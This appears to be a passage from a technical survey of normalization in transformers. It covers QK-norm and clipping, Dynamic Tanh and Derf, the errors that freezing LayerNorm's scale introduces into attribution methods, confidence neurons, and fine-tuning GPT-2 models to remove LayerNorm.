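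On balance, QK-norm makes it harder to derive a head's behaviour from its weights and modestly easier to interpret scores from actual runs. It makes no difference to attribution graphs that freeze the attention weights, because these graphs are not meant to explain the scores.

### Controlling the logits without a new denominator

Some methods keep attention logits from growing during training but leave ordinary attention in the finished model, so the scores keep their simpler form. QK-Clip, introduced with the Kimi K2 model, shrinks a head's query and key weights whenever that head's largest logit passes a threshold.

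Han and colleagues compared clipping with QK-norm in 400-million-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The models used multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed vector for each token instead of full keys. The QK-norm model had lower training loss throughout and averaged 46.33 percent on eight benchmarks, compared with 44.75 percent for the clipped model. In a stress test at a learning rate of 0.02, the clipped model diverged at step 884, while the QK-norm model kept improving.

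Anson and Aitchison lower the learning rate of a head's query weights as its key weights grow, and vice versa. In models with about 1 billion parameters and ordinary attention, this method was as stable as QK-norm at high learning rates and trained roughly 10 percent faster, but its loss was slightly higher. Clipping was unstable at the highest learning rate they tested, 0.03. Their runs lasted only 5,000 steps, or about 1 billion tokens, so it is unknown whether the method would control the logits in a full training run.

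## Training without normalization: Dynamic Tanh and Derf

QK-norm adds normalization to a transformer, while other designs try to do without it. The Outlier Protected block does not normalize its sublayers' inputs but usually keeps QK-norm. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced every normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh (DyT), a function applied to each coordinate separately.

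### An S-curve made of straight lines

The idea for Dynamic Tanh came from plotting how trained LayerNorms change their inputs. Zhu and colleagues ran inputs through an image classifier, a speech model and an image generator, and plotted each coordinate's value before LayerNorm against its value afterward, leaving out the gain and bias. In early layers, the points lay close to a straight line. In deeper layers, they often formed an S-curve like that of tanh. About 99 percent of the points lay in the nearly straight middle of the curve, and the rest were extreme values that LayerNorm had squashed.

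For any one token, LayerNorm's output is a straight-line function of its input. When the points are coloured by token, each token's points form a line with slope $1/\sigma$, which varies between tokens. Tokens with widely spread values have shallow lines, and only these tokens have points far from zero. Together, the short steep lines in the middle and the long shallow ones at the edges look like an S.

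Stollenwerk (2025), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, derives the curve for RMSNorm. Let $R$ be the length of the vector formed by all coordinates except $x_i$. Then, before the gain,

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{R^2 + x_i^2}}$$

A large coordinate increases its own divisor. If a vector has 4,096 coordinates and all but one are near 1, $R$ is about 64. Normalization then leaves a value of 1 in the remaining coordinate at about 1.0, but reduces 10 to 9.9, 100 to 54, and 1,000 to 64.

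If $R$ were the same for every token, this would be a fixed function of one coordinate. Getting tanh takes a rougher approximation. The derivative of RMSNorm is

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(\delta_{ij} - \frac{y_i y_j}{d}\right)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Stollenwerk drops the terms that connect different coordinates and treats $\lVert x\rVert$ as a constant $r$. Solving the equation that remains gives $y_i = \sqrt{d}\,\tanh(x_i/r)$. In a simulation with one growing outlier, the best-fitting tanh missed RMSNorm's output for the outlier by 0.33 on average, while the square-root function with a constant $R$ missed it by less than 0.01.

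### What DyT computes

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

Each DyT layer has one learned number, $\alpha$, which sets how large a value can get before tanh flattens it. The gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ then rescale and shift each coordinate, as in LayerNorm.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, the gain is one and the bias is zero. An ordinary value of 1 becomes 0.20, and a spike of 1,000 becomes 1.00. The spike is now only five times as large as the ordinary value. A spike of 500 would also become 1.00, so the next sublayer would receive the same value for either spike.

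In an image classifier, Zhu and colleagues found that $\alpha$ rose and fell during training with the inverse of the activations' standard deviation. It therefore partly normalizes the activations, but it has one value for all tokens, which stays fixed after training. The tanh is also necessary, since models that only multiplied by $\alpha$ diverged. Removing $\alpha$ and keeping the tanh lowered accuracy from 82.5 to 81.1 percent.

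### The first results

For language, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of The Pile, a public text collection. DyT's training loss was 0.01 higher than RMSNorm's at the two smaller sizes and equal at the two larger ones. The two methods' average scores on 15 benchmarks were identical to three decimal places at every size. DyT also reduced the computation time for training the 7-billion-parameter model by 8 percent.

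Results in other domains were similar. A large image classifier's ImageNet accuracy rose from 83.1 to 83.6 percent, speech and DNA models performed about as well as before, and the largest image generator got slightly worse.

The language models needed more adjustment than the term "drop-in replacement" suggests. The team added a learned multiplier after the token embeddings and tuned the starting value of $\alpha$ in runs of 30 billion tokens. Most other models worked with a starting value of 0.5, although the large image classifier diverged above 0.6. For Llama, the best values depended on the model's width:

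| Coordinates in the stream | Best starting $\alpha$ before attention | Best starting $\alpha$ elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2,048 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4,096 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 8,192 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Varying the depth from 8 to 64 layers did not change these values.

Depth may still affect stability. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) calculates how much gradients grow as they propagate back through an untrained network. The residual stream's variance $q$ increases linearly with depth with either LayerNorm or tanh. Each MLP sublayer multiplies the squared size of the gradient by one plus a term proportional to the average squared slope of the LayerNorm or tanh at its input. For LayerNorm, this average is $1/q$. A tanh is flat except near zero, and the share of coordinates near zero falls only as $1/\sqrt{q}$, so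 its average squared slope falls more slowly than LayerNorm's.

The difference builds up over many layers. The product of $1 + 0.1/b$ for $b$ from 1 to 100 is about 1.7, while the product of $1 + 0.1/\sqrt{b}$ over the same range is about 6.3. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the growth, and in Alekseev's tests on image classifiers it allowed stable training over a wider range of depths and learning rates. The theory treats the network as extremely wide, so it cannot explain why width determined the best starting value of $\alpha$ for Llama.

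### Other teams' language models

Later comparisons have been less favourable to DyT. Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, trained it as a baseline for their own method, and Abouzeid (2026), in *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, tested it with two optimizers. The table also includes Qiu and colleagues' result from the experiments on massive activations. The losses come from different datasets, so they are comparable only within a row.

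| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | RMSNorm loss | DyT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abouzeid, AdamW | 1B | 1B | 3.883 | 4.201 |
| Abouzeid, Muon | 1B | 1B | 3.322 | 3.541 |
| Byun and colleagues | 374M | 7.5B | 3.216 | 3.299 |
| Byun and colleagues | 1B | 20B | 2.877 | 2.894 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 2B | 120B | 1.964 | 2.216 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 7B | 200B | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 70B | 200B | 1.45 | 1.45 |

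Except in Qiu and colleagues' result, the gap is smaller in longer runs. This would fit a method that learns more slowly at first and then catches up, but tuning is an equally good explanation. Abouzeid started $\alpha$ at 0.5 and 0.3 in a model with 2,048 coordinates, while the best values at that width in the Llama experiments were 1.0 and 0.5. Byun and colleagues chose each method's settings on their larger model and reused them for the smaller one, where DyT did worse. Qiu and colleagues' DyT model converged only at a learning rate far below the baseline's.

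Sun, Canziani and colleagues, by contrast, matched their Pre-LN baseline with DyT at 7 billion parameters. DyT can apparently match RMSNorm in large language models, but it works in a narrower range of settings.

In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) varied the amount of training data instead. The LayerNorm version of a 64-million-parameter model memorized its training set after about 160 passes over a million tokens of Wikipedia text. Its loss was 0.12 on that text and 9.38 on new text. The DyT version reached 2.47 and 6.82, so it memorized less and generalized better. With 118 million tokens, memorization was no longer the main problem, and DyT's loss on new text was 4.31, compared with 3.63 for LayerNorm. These runs were short, with fewer than two tokens of distinct text per parameter, so they are weak evidence about full training runs.

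Verma also trained six small Llama-style models with DyT, and in two of them the loss barely fell from its starting value. The cause seems to be an interaction with SwiGLU, Llama's MLP design. All three runs with a different MLP succeeded, while replacing other Llama components did not prevent the failures. The failure is avoidable, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama trained successfully with DyT.

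### The search that led to Derf

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, looked for a better function than tanh. They first tested four properties by altering S-shaped functions in an image classifier with about 82 percent accuracy:

- **Centred on zero.** Shifting the output up or down by 0.5 lowered accuracy slightly, and a shift of 2 made training fail. Small shifts of the input did no harm.
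- **Bounded.** Clipping functions that grow without limit usually helped a little. Slow growth was tolerable, but $x^{2/3}$ grew too fast to train.
- **Sensitive near zero.** Making tanh flat between −2 and 2 cost 1.4 points of accuracy, and widening the flat part to ±3 made training fail.
- **Monotonic.** A function that always falls worked about as well as one that always rises, but a sine wave scored a point lower.

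They then compared functions with all four properties on image classification and generation. The best was the error function, which gives Dynamic erf, or Derf:

$$\text{Derf}(x) = \gamma \odot \text{erf}(\alpha x + s) + \beta, \qquad \text{erf}(z) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_0^z e^{-t^2}\,dt$$

The learned number $s$ shifts the input. The error function looks much like tanh but flattens sooner, reaching 0.99 at an input of 1.82, compared with 2.65 for tanh. Rescaling tanh to match the error function as closely as possible did not reproduce Derf's results.

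The search also tested the square-root function that imitates RMSNorm almost exactly. It scored 82.3 percent, the same as LayerNorm but below tanh (82.6) and erf (82.8), which imitate RMSNorm less closely.

| Model and measure | Usual normalization | DyT | Derf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large image classifier, accuracy | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| Largest image generator, FID (lower is better) | 19.94 | 20.83 | 18.92 |
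| Large speech model, loss | 1.92 | 1.91 | 1.90 |
| Caduceus, a DNA model, accuracy | 86.9% | 86.9% | 87.3% |
| GPT-2, 124M parameters, loss | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |

*The usual normalization is RMSNorm for Caduceus and LayerNorm for the others.*

### Does Derf generalize better?

Chen, Lu and colleagues argue that Derf improves generalization rather than the fit to the training data. To measure fit fairly, they turned off the random changes some models use during training and recomputed the loss on the training set. The normalized models had the lowest training loss in all ten comparisons, followed by Derf and then DyT. For the smaller image classifier, the losses were 0.262, 0.268 and 0.271, although Derf had the best test accuracy. They suggest that a function with a few fixed parameters cannot adapt to each input as normalization does, which limits overfitting.

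The measurements support this argument for images, where a model sees the same examples many times, and Verma's experiments with DyT also suggest it. But by the same argument, language models should benefit less, because they usually see most of their training text only once or a few times. Limiting overfitting should help them less, while they would still fit the training data worse. The GPT-2 results are consistent with this, since Derf's training loss was 0.022 higher than LayerNorm's and its validation loss was equal.

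That GPT-2 model is the only language model in the Derf paper, and the team tuned its starting $\alpha$ for both DyT and Derf. In Abouzeid's short runs at 1 billion parameters, Derf's loss was 0.31 higher than RMSNorm's with AdamW and 0.97 higher with Muon. Muon made the weights grow about twice as fast, and by step 950 the error function had flattened 83 percent of the values in the last layer. Training never crashed, so a developer could miss the problem in a short trial. Lowering the starting $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.3 removed about 80 percent of the gap. Nobody has yet shown that Derf matches RMSNorm in a large language model.

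### What an analyst gains and loses

With either function, there is no shared divisor, and each coordinate of a sublayer's input depends on only one coordinate of the residual stream. A component that writes only to coordinate 7 changes only coordinate 7 of the next sublayer's input. The gain and bias still fold into the next weight matrix.

But contributions to the residual stream no longer add linearly after the tanh. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and two components each write 2 to the same coordinate. The next sublayer receives $\tanh(2)$, or 0.96. Removing one component leaves $\tanh(1)$, or 0.76, so its true effect is 0.20. An analyst could imitate a frozen scale by recording the ratio of output to input, $0.96/4 = 0.24$, but this would attribute 0.48 to each component, more than twice its true effect. Attribution patching, which uses the slope of the curve, estimates only 0.07, about a third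 of the true effect.

Freezing RMSNorm's divisor also causes errors, but in a wide model, removing an ordinary component barely changes the divisor. With DyT, the error depends on how far along the tanh curve each coordinate lies, and a wider model does not reduce it. Freezing DyT also takes one number per coordinate for each token, instead of one per token, or 4,096 per token in a model as wide as Llama-3-8B. Direct logit attribution has the same problem, because DyT also replaces the final normalization before the unembedding.

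The approximation would be good if nearly all values stayed in the middle of the curve, where tanh is close to linear. At $\alpha x = 0.3$, $\tanh(\alpha x)$ is only 3 percent below $\alpha x$. However, Verma found that 23 percent of the inputs in a DyT language model had $\lvert\alpha x\rvert$ above 2, even in the setting with the most data.

The rotation symmetry of a folded RMSNorm model also disappears. With $\alpha = 1$, DyT's tanh maps the vector (2, 0) to (0.96, 0), which has length 0.96. It maps the same vector rotated by 45 degrees, (1.41, 1.41), to (0.89, 0.89), which has length 1.26. An analyst can't rotate the stream without changing the model, so methods that depend on rotation, such as SliceGPT and QuaRot, would not carry over directly. The coordinates now have a special role in the computation, as the hidden units of an MLP do. This might encourage a model to store concepts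 along single coordinates, but none of these studies tested that. In Sun, Canziani and colleagues' experiments, DyT shrank massive activations, although attention sinks became more common.

### SCALAR: a cheaper derivative

DyT has a clear practical advantage in one kind of analysis. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) studied how the features of one sparse autoencoder affect those of another later in the model. One of their methods, the Jacobian autoencoder, penalizes these effects during training to keep them few, so it must repeatedly compute the derivative of every active later feature with respect to every active earlier one.

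They used a four-layer language model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare, and replaced its LayerNorm with DyT by fine-tuning. For an MLP sublayer together with its skip connection, the derivative is then

$$J = E\,\big(I + W_2\, D_{\text{MLP}}\, W_1\, D_{\text{DyT}}\big)\,U$$

Here $U$ turns the active earlier features into a stream vector, $E$ maps the result to the active later features, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's weights. The matrices $D_{\text{MLP}}$ and $D_{\text{DyT}}$ hold the slopes of the two non-linear functions. Each function acts on one number at a time, so both matrices are diagonal and multiplying by them takes little compute. LayerNorm's derivative, by contrast, has an entry for every pair of coordinates. For a model the size of GPT-2 Small, the team estimated that storing this derivative for a full text would take 768 megabytes, compared with 3 for DyT.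 However, at four bytes per number, the LayerNorm figure should be about 2.4 gigabytes.

The SCALAR score measures how many connections between features matter. The researchers ranked the connections by estimated strength, kept only the strongest, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. They repeated this with different numbers of connections and took the area under the resulting curve. A low score means a few connections are enough to keep the predictions close to the original ones.

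Across the MLPs alone, Jacobian autoencoders had a total score 8.5 percent lower than standard ones (lower is better), but they did better in only two of the four layers. This comparison leaves out the DyT step before the MLP. The other design, the Staircase autoencoder, lets later layers reuse earlier features. Across whole transformer layers, its score was 29 percent higher than the standard design's, but 63 percent lower after dividing by the number of possible connections. Reusing features creates many more possible connections, so at least part of that improvement comes from the larger divisor.

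All these scores come from comparing types of autoencoder within the same DyT model. Fillingham and colleagues did not run the same test with LayerNorm, so it is unknown whether DyT itself makes the connections between features sparser. They name fine-tuning a model until it no longer needs LayerNorm as another way to make the derivative practical to compute.

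## GPT-2 analysed with and without its LayerNorm

Dynamic Tanh replaces LayerNorm with another non-linear function. Researchers can avoid this by fine-tuning a trained model to work with a constant in place of LayerNorm's divisor. The remaining operations are linear and can be folded into the adjacent weights. Heimersheim did this with GPT-2 Small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), and Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four GPT-2 models, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters. Comparing these models with ordinary GPT-2 shows how much error comes from freezing the scale.

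### What a frozen scale misses

Direct logit attribution freezes one normalization divisor per token, while attribution graphs freeze all of them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) first builds a replacement model, in which transcoders that can write to several later layers imitate the MLPs. It then freezes the divisors as usual, so its graphs cannot represent a component that acts by changing a divisor.

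Suppose the final normalization scales vectors to length one, the final residual stream is (3, 4), and a token's logit is the first coordinate after normalization. One component contributed (0, 4) to the stream. The stream has length 5, so the logit is 0.6. With the divisor frozen at 5, the component adds (0, 0.8) to the normalized vector and nothing to the logit. Removing the component leaves (3, 0), which normalizes to (1, 0), and the logit rises to 1. So the component lowers the logit by 0.4, but the estimate with the frozen divisor is zero.

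For any final stream $r$, component $c$ and output direction $w$, this normalization gives

$$\text{frozen estimate} - \text{true effect} = \left(\frac{1}{\lVert r-c\rVert} - \frac{1}{\lVert r\rVert}\right)(r-c)\cdot w$$

The error depends on how much the component changes the stream's length and on the logit that the rest of the stream gives the token. If that logit is 30 and removing the component shortens the stream by 1 percent, the error is about 0.3, even if the component itself contributes nothing to the token's logit. A component with a small direct effect can therefore have a large relative error.

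Baroni and colleagues measured the frozen estimate's error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. They divided the average gap between the estimate and the true effect by the average size of the true effect. The result was 49 percent (confidence interval 30 to 66) for the original model and 58 percent (39 to 75) for a version they had fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place. These intervals are wide, so the two models may not differ.

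These figures may overstate the practical problem. They concern the logit of the correct next token, and part of the error may be the same for every token. That shared part would not change the softmax probabilities or the logit difference an analyst might use to compare two candidate words.

### Confidence neurons

Some neurons in trained models work like the component (0, 4). *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies neurons in the last MLP that have large output weights but hardly affect any logit directly. Weight decay would probably have shrunk these weights if they did nothing useful.

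The unembedding matrix makes such neurons possible. In GPT-2 Small, it maps the 768-dimensional residual stream to 50,257 logits, and about a dozen directions in the stream have almost no effect on any of them. The neurons write almost entirely along these directions. When a neuron's output grows, the norm of the stream increases, the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number, and the other components' contributions to the logits shrink in proportion. The ranking of the tokens hardly changes, but their probabilities become more even. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the norm increases by 50 percent, the probabilities become about 56, 29 and 15 percent.

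Stolfo and colleagues call these neurons entropy neurons, and others call them confidence neurons. To test the explanation, they fixed a neuron's activation at its average value and measured the change in loss twice, once with the final divisor recomputed and once with it frozen. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small. They differed substantially for six confidence neurons, and in some cases the change in loss with the divisor frozen was only a small fraction of the change with it recomputed.

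The same kind of neuron appears in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7B. Gemma and Llama use RMSNorm, so the mechanism requires only the division. In a case study of repeated text, these neurons lowered the model's confidence that the repetition would continue. This raises the loss slightly when the prediction is right but avoids a large loss when it is wrong.

Two differences may explain why the result for random neurons seems to conflict with the 49 percent error for attention heads. A whole head can change the stream's length much more than a typical neuron can, and Stolfo and colleagues measured the loss, which does not change when all logits shift by the same amount. Freezing the scale is probably adequate for most single neurons and less reliable for heads, but it hides the main effect of confidence neurons.

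### Weaning GPT-2 off LayerNorm

The removal procedure replaces each LayerNorm with

$$\text{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}+\beta$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is an average standard deviation, fixed for all tokens. Because it is constant, the whole operation folds into the next weight matrix. This approximation is plausible because a token's standard deviation at a given point in GPT-2 varies little from text to text. The exceptions are the first token and the end-of-text marker, whose vectors are much longer.

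Heimersheim found that freezing every divisor in GPT-2 Small at once damaged the model so badly that fine-tuning could not recover it. The loss became undefined or stayed far above 20, whereas assigning every token equal probability would give 10.8. Freezing one LayerNorm at a time worked. This usually made the loss jump, sometimes to about 20, but further training brought it back down.

Two other choices made the process more stable. Heimersheim treated the normalization for the queries and keys separately from that for the values, although GPT-2 computes all three from the same normalized vector. Freezing the value normalization caused more trouble, probably because softmax keeps the attention weights between 0 and 1 however large the scores become, whereas a value vector of the wrong size goes straight into the head's output. Heimersheim also gave the first token and the end-of-text marker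 their own constant, then removed this exception near the end of training.

This second constant failed in the larger models, where withdrawing it almost always caused a jump in loss from which training never recovered, as Baroni and colleagues report. They replaced it with an auxiliary loss that penalizes differences in standard deviation between tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma_{\text{token}}-\hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

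The target $\hat\sigma$ is the average over ordinary tokens in the batch. The penalty also applies to the first token and the end-of-text marker, so it pushes their standard deviations towards that average. It applies only at the final normalization, which every token's stream passes through.

The full procedure goes through the model in this order, with a few training steps after each removal:

1. the normalization before each MLP, from the first layer to the last
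2. the normalization before the queries and keys in each layer
3. the normalization before the values in each layer
4. the final normalization before the unembedding

Eliminating LayerNorm takes 37 removals in GPT-2 Small and 145 in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 Small, they take place between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step run. The GPT-2 XL run takes 800 steps, with the last removal at step 722. Each step uses about half a million tokens.

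The constant must match the model's current activations. Heimersheim calculated the averages from 16 prompts before fine-tuning began, but activations drift as the model trains. Baroni and colleagues recomputed each average during training and fixed it only when they removed the corresponding LayerNorm. For the two largest models, they also smoothed the averages over successive batches, because small batches gave unreliable estimates.

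### How well the models predict text

To separate the effect of removing LayerNorm from the effect of extra training, Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned a control version of each model for the same number of steps, with LayerNorm intact and without the auxiliary loss. They trained on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and also tested on The Pile and a filtered version of it that excludes texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

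| Model | OpenWebText, control | OpenWebText, no LayerNorm | Filtered Pile, control | Filtered Pile, no LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

*Average loss per token (lower is better).*

The differences are small but consistent, and longer training did not shrink them. Heimersheim's best version of GPT-2 Small had a smaller gap on OpenWebText, with a loss of 3.000 against 2.966 for its control, so the procedure may have room for improvement. The model's loss on The Pile was 0.05 higher than the control's. Heimersheim roughly estimates that this is equivalent to reducing a model from 117 million parameters to 93 million with the same training compute.

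The altered GPT-2 XL has a serious failure that does not show up on the filtered version of The Pile. On the unfiltered version, its average loss is 130, compared with 2.47 for its control. Its median loss is only 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01, because three of the 10,000 test texts account for nearly all the excess. One is a legal document, one mixes computer code with a political column and a football report, and one joins a software licence to code. The high losses start at form feeds, tabs and unusual line breaks, and reach the millions on single tokens.

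LayerNorm would have prevented losses of this size. It gives every vector a fixed length before applying the gain and bias, so the final layers' weights limit how large each logit can be. Without it, an unusual token can produce a very long vector, later tokens can pick up that vector through attention, and nothing limits the logits. In all three texts, the loss first exceeds 50 at one token and later grows by orders of magnitude.

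This failure is rare even for unfamiliar tokens. Tabs are common in The Pile, yet the failure occurred in only three texts. But the average loss on ordinary text does not reveal it, so an analyst who uses the altered GPT-2 XL on code should check the loss on each prompt.

### Removing all the normalizations together

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, found a way to remove every LayerNorm at the same time. They blend each LayerNorm with a linear replacement:

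$$\beta + g\,\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + (1-g)\,c\,\tilde\gamma\odot(x-\mu)$$

A single gate, $g$, controls the whole model and falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during fine-tuning. The constant $c$ is chosen to make the two versions match as closely as possible when the change begins, and the new gain $\tilde\gamma$ remains trainable. Heimersheim had briefly tried fading out individual layers but did not publish the results.

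Kanavalau and colleagues also explain why the final normalization is harder to remove than the others. With it in place, lengthening the final vector has no effect on the loss. Without it, a model can lower its loss on tokens it already predicts correctly just by scaling up all the logits. For example, if the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first token is correct, doubling them lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.14. They call this "logit chasing", and logits did grow rapidly when they trained small models from scratch without a final normalization.

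Their proof covers only tokens that the model predicts correctly. A confidently wrong prediction pushes the logits the other way, so logits tend to grow but don't have to in every model. To prevent this growth, they add a penalty that holds the final vector near a fixed length. Baroni and colleagues instead use an average over the current batch as the target, which can rise along with the vectors and so doesn't fix their overall size.

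| Model | Control | Removed one at a time | Gate, all removed | Gate, final LayerNorm kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.851 | 2.885 | 2.833 | 2.838 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.575 | 2.658 | 2.625 | 2.594 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.623 | 2.750 | 2.654 | 2.786 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.467 | 130.220 | 2.650 | 2.530 |

*Average loss on the unfiltered Pile. The control and one-at-a-time models are from Baroni and colleagues.*

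The gate avoids the failure in GPT-2 XL, although the fully altered model has a slightly higher loss on OpenWebText, 2.531 compared with 2.505. Because the experiment changes both the removal schedule and the penalty, it is unclear which one helped. Unfamiliar tokens also remain a weakness. The fully altered GPT-2 XL has a loss 0.18 higher than the control on the unfiltered Pile, but only 0.02 higher on the filtered version.

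Training was more stable with the final LayerNorm kept, but this only partly solves the problem for analysts. Components inside the model no longer affect each other through LayerNorm's divisor, but direct logit attribution still requires freezing one scale per token. Confidence neurons might also still work, though Kanavalau and colleagues did not test this.

### What changed inside the models

Removing LayerNorm reduced the error of direct logit attribution in GPT-2 Small from 49 percent to zero. The error had to disappear because, without LayerNorm, the logits are a linear function of the final residual stream, so subtracting a component has exactly the effect that the method calculates. This result confirms that the removal worked, but it does not show whether the model has become easier to understand in other ways.

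Attribution patching is the more informative test. Baroni and colleagues used 480 prompts in which the model has to choose the correct one of two names to complete a sentence. They swapped the whole residual stream before each layer and compared the gradient-based estimate of the swap's effect with the measured effect. Removing LayerNorm did not make the estimates more accurate. On their measure, the average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers.

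This suggests that softmax and the MLPs cause most of the remaining error. The test covers only one task, in the smallest model, and at the place where attribution patching was already known to work badly. Removing LayerNorm could still improve the estimates for smaller components such as single heads.

The first token's vector changed most. In ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the attention sublayer in layer 3 lengthens it from about 500 to 3,600, many times the length of other tokens' vectors. In the altered model, its length stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer. With a constant divisor, a vector nine times as long is still nine times as long when it reaches the next sublayer, which creates strong pressure during fine-tuning to shorten it. The auxiliary loss adds to this pressure, but the researchers saw the same change without it.

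Removing LayerNorm left most attention sinks in place. The share of heads in which the first token receives at least 30 percent of the attention fell only from 55.3 to 45.3 percent. In Li's experiment with GPT-2, holding the largest coordinates fixed also hardly changed attention to the first token. The first token in GPT-2 can evidently be a sink without having a very long vector.

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium stops its confidence neurons from working. The same three neurons stand out in the original, the control and the model without LayerNorm, and they still write mainly along directions that the unembedding ignores. In the original model, fixing all three at their average values lowers the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens, by more than 3 percent, but changes the loss by only 0.1 percent. In the model without LayerNorm,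 fixing them changes neither entropy nor loss. The neurons still increase the length of the residual stream, but the model no longer divides the stream by a value that depends on its length.

The altered GPT-2 Medium is also overconfident. Its average entropy is 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose to 0.034, from about 0.019. (The paper prints the original figure as 0.0019, which is outside its own confidence interval.)

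The loss of these neurons explains only part of the change. When the researchers disabled the top three in the GPT-2 Small control, its entropy matched the altered model's, but its loss was still about 0.06 lower. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the neurons, and it can make a model more confident on its own. In GPT-2 XL, the control's entropy fell from 2.396 to 2.358, while the altered model's was 2.381. The largest altered model is therefore less confident than its control on ordinary text, although it fails badly on the three unusual texts.

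### Proofs about a model without LayerNorm

A linear final step also makes some claims about a model easier to prove. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed all 25 LayerNorms from a model the size of GPT-2 Small that used a piecewise-linear activation function and an alternative to softmax that can give tokens exactly zero attention. The loss rose by 0.0087, from 3.197 to 3.206. This comparison somewhat favours removal because the altered model received 5,000 more training steps than the original.

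Suppose the model prefers one closing quotation mark to another, and their logits differ by $m$. Without a final normalization, changing each coordinate of the final stream by up to $\epsilon$ can reduce this difference by at most $\epsilon\lVert u_1-u_2\rVert_1$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two tokens' output directions and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. If $m$ is larger than this bound, no such change can reverse the preference. With LayerNorm, the calculation would also have to account for how each change affects the divisor.

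Removing LayerNorm did not make the model's circuits simple. Somani looked for a small set of components that could choose the right closing bracket on every test prompt, but the only exact solution kept all 144 attention heads. For quotation marks, the model still answered 1,256 of 1,280 prompts correctly without the two attention heads in the selected circuit, because it had another way to find the answer. Somani proved several properties of a three-connection circuit for quotation marks, but only after replacing its attention head's scoring with a short program. The proofs apply to that modified model on those 1,280 prompts.

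### Can the altered model stand in for GPT-2?

The altered models are good subjects for research on how a language model can work. They predict ordinary text almost as well as GPT-2, and an analyst can add up contributions to their logits exactly. Heimersheim proposed them mainly for this purpose, because a full explanation of any capable language model would be progress.

It is less certain that a finding about an altered model also holds for the original. Activation patching gives much the same results with and without LayerNorm on the name-completion task, which suggests that fine-tuning left the mechanism for that task in place. But no one has compared the models circuit by circuit, and Heimersheim says it is unknown how well findings transfer. Findings about confidence, calibration or the first token should not be expected to transfer, because the models measurably differ in those respects.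 For other behaviour, an analyst could form an explanation in the altered model and check it in GPT-2 with activation patching, which recomputes every LayerNorm divisor.

Heimersheim also argues that if a model can adapt so easily to fixed divisors, freezing them during analysis probably doesn't hide much of importance. I would give this argument less weight than direct measurements. Fine-tuning shows that a model can learn to work without LayerNorm, but the original model fails completely when its divisors are frozen at one constant for all tokens. Attribution is a much milder approximation because it uses each token's own recorded divisor. Even so, frozen scales hide some behaviour, and the confidence neurons are a clear example.

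In 2025, Baroni and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". They narrowed this claim for the 2026 ICLR conference, changing the paper's title to *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* and writing that LayerNorm is "not essential at inference" for comparable performance in these models. The narrower claim fits the evidence better.

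### Why larger models are harder

Kanavalau and colleagues' experiments also go no further than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that is small by current standards. Baroni and colleagues' conference slides list LayerNorm removal in other models as an open question, along with the causes of overconfidence and of instability during removal. The team had started to adapt the method to Pythia but ran out of time.

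Compute is one obstacle to removing LayerNorm from larger models, though probably not the main one. The amount of text needed grew more slowly than the models, from about 160 million tokens for GPT-2 Small to 410 million for GPT-2 XL, which has 12 times as many parameters. Computing time rose from 1.5 to 26 GPU hours. These figures leave out failed runs and the search for good settings. Gradients often exploded during removal, especially at the value normalizations, and Baroni and colleagues had to restart from saved checkpoints. They trained on a single GPU, and larger models would need code that spreads the work over several.

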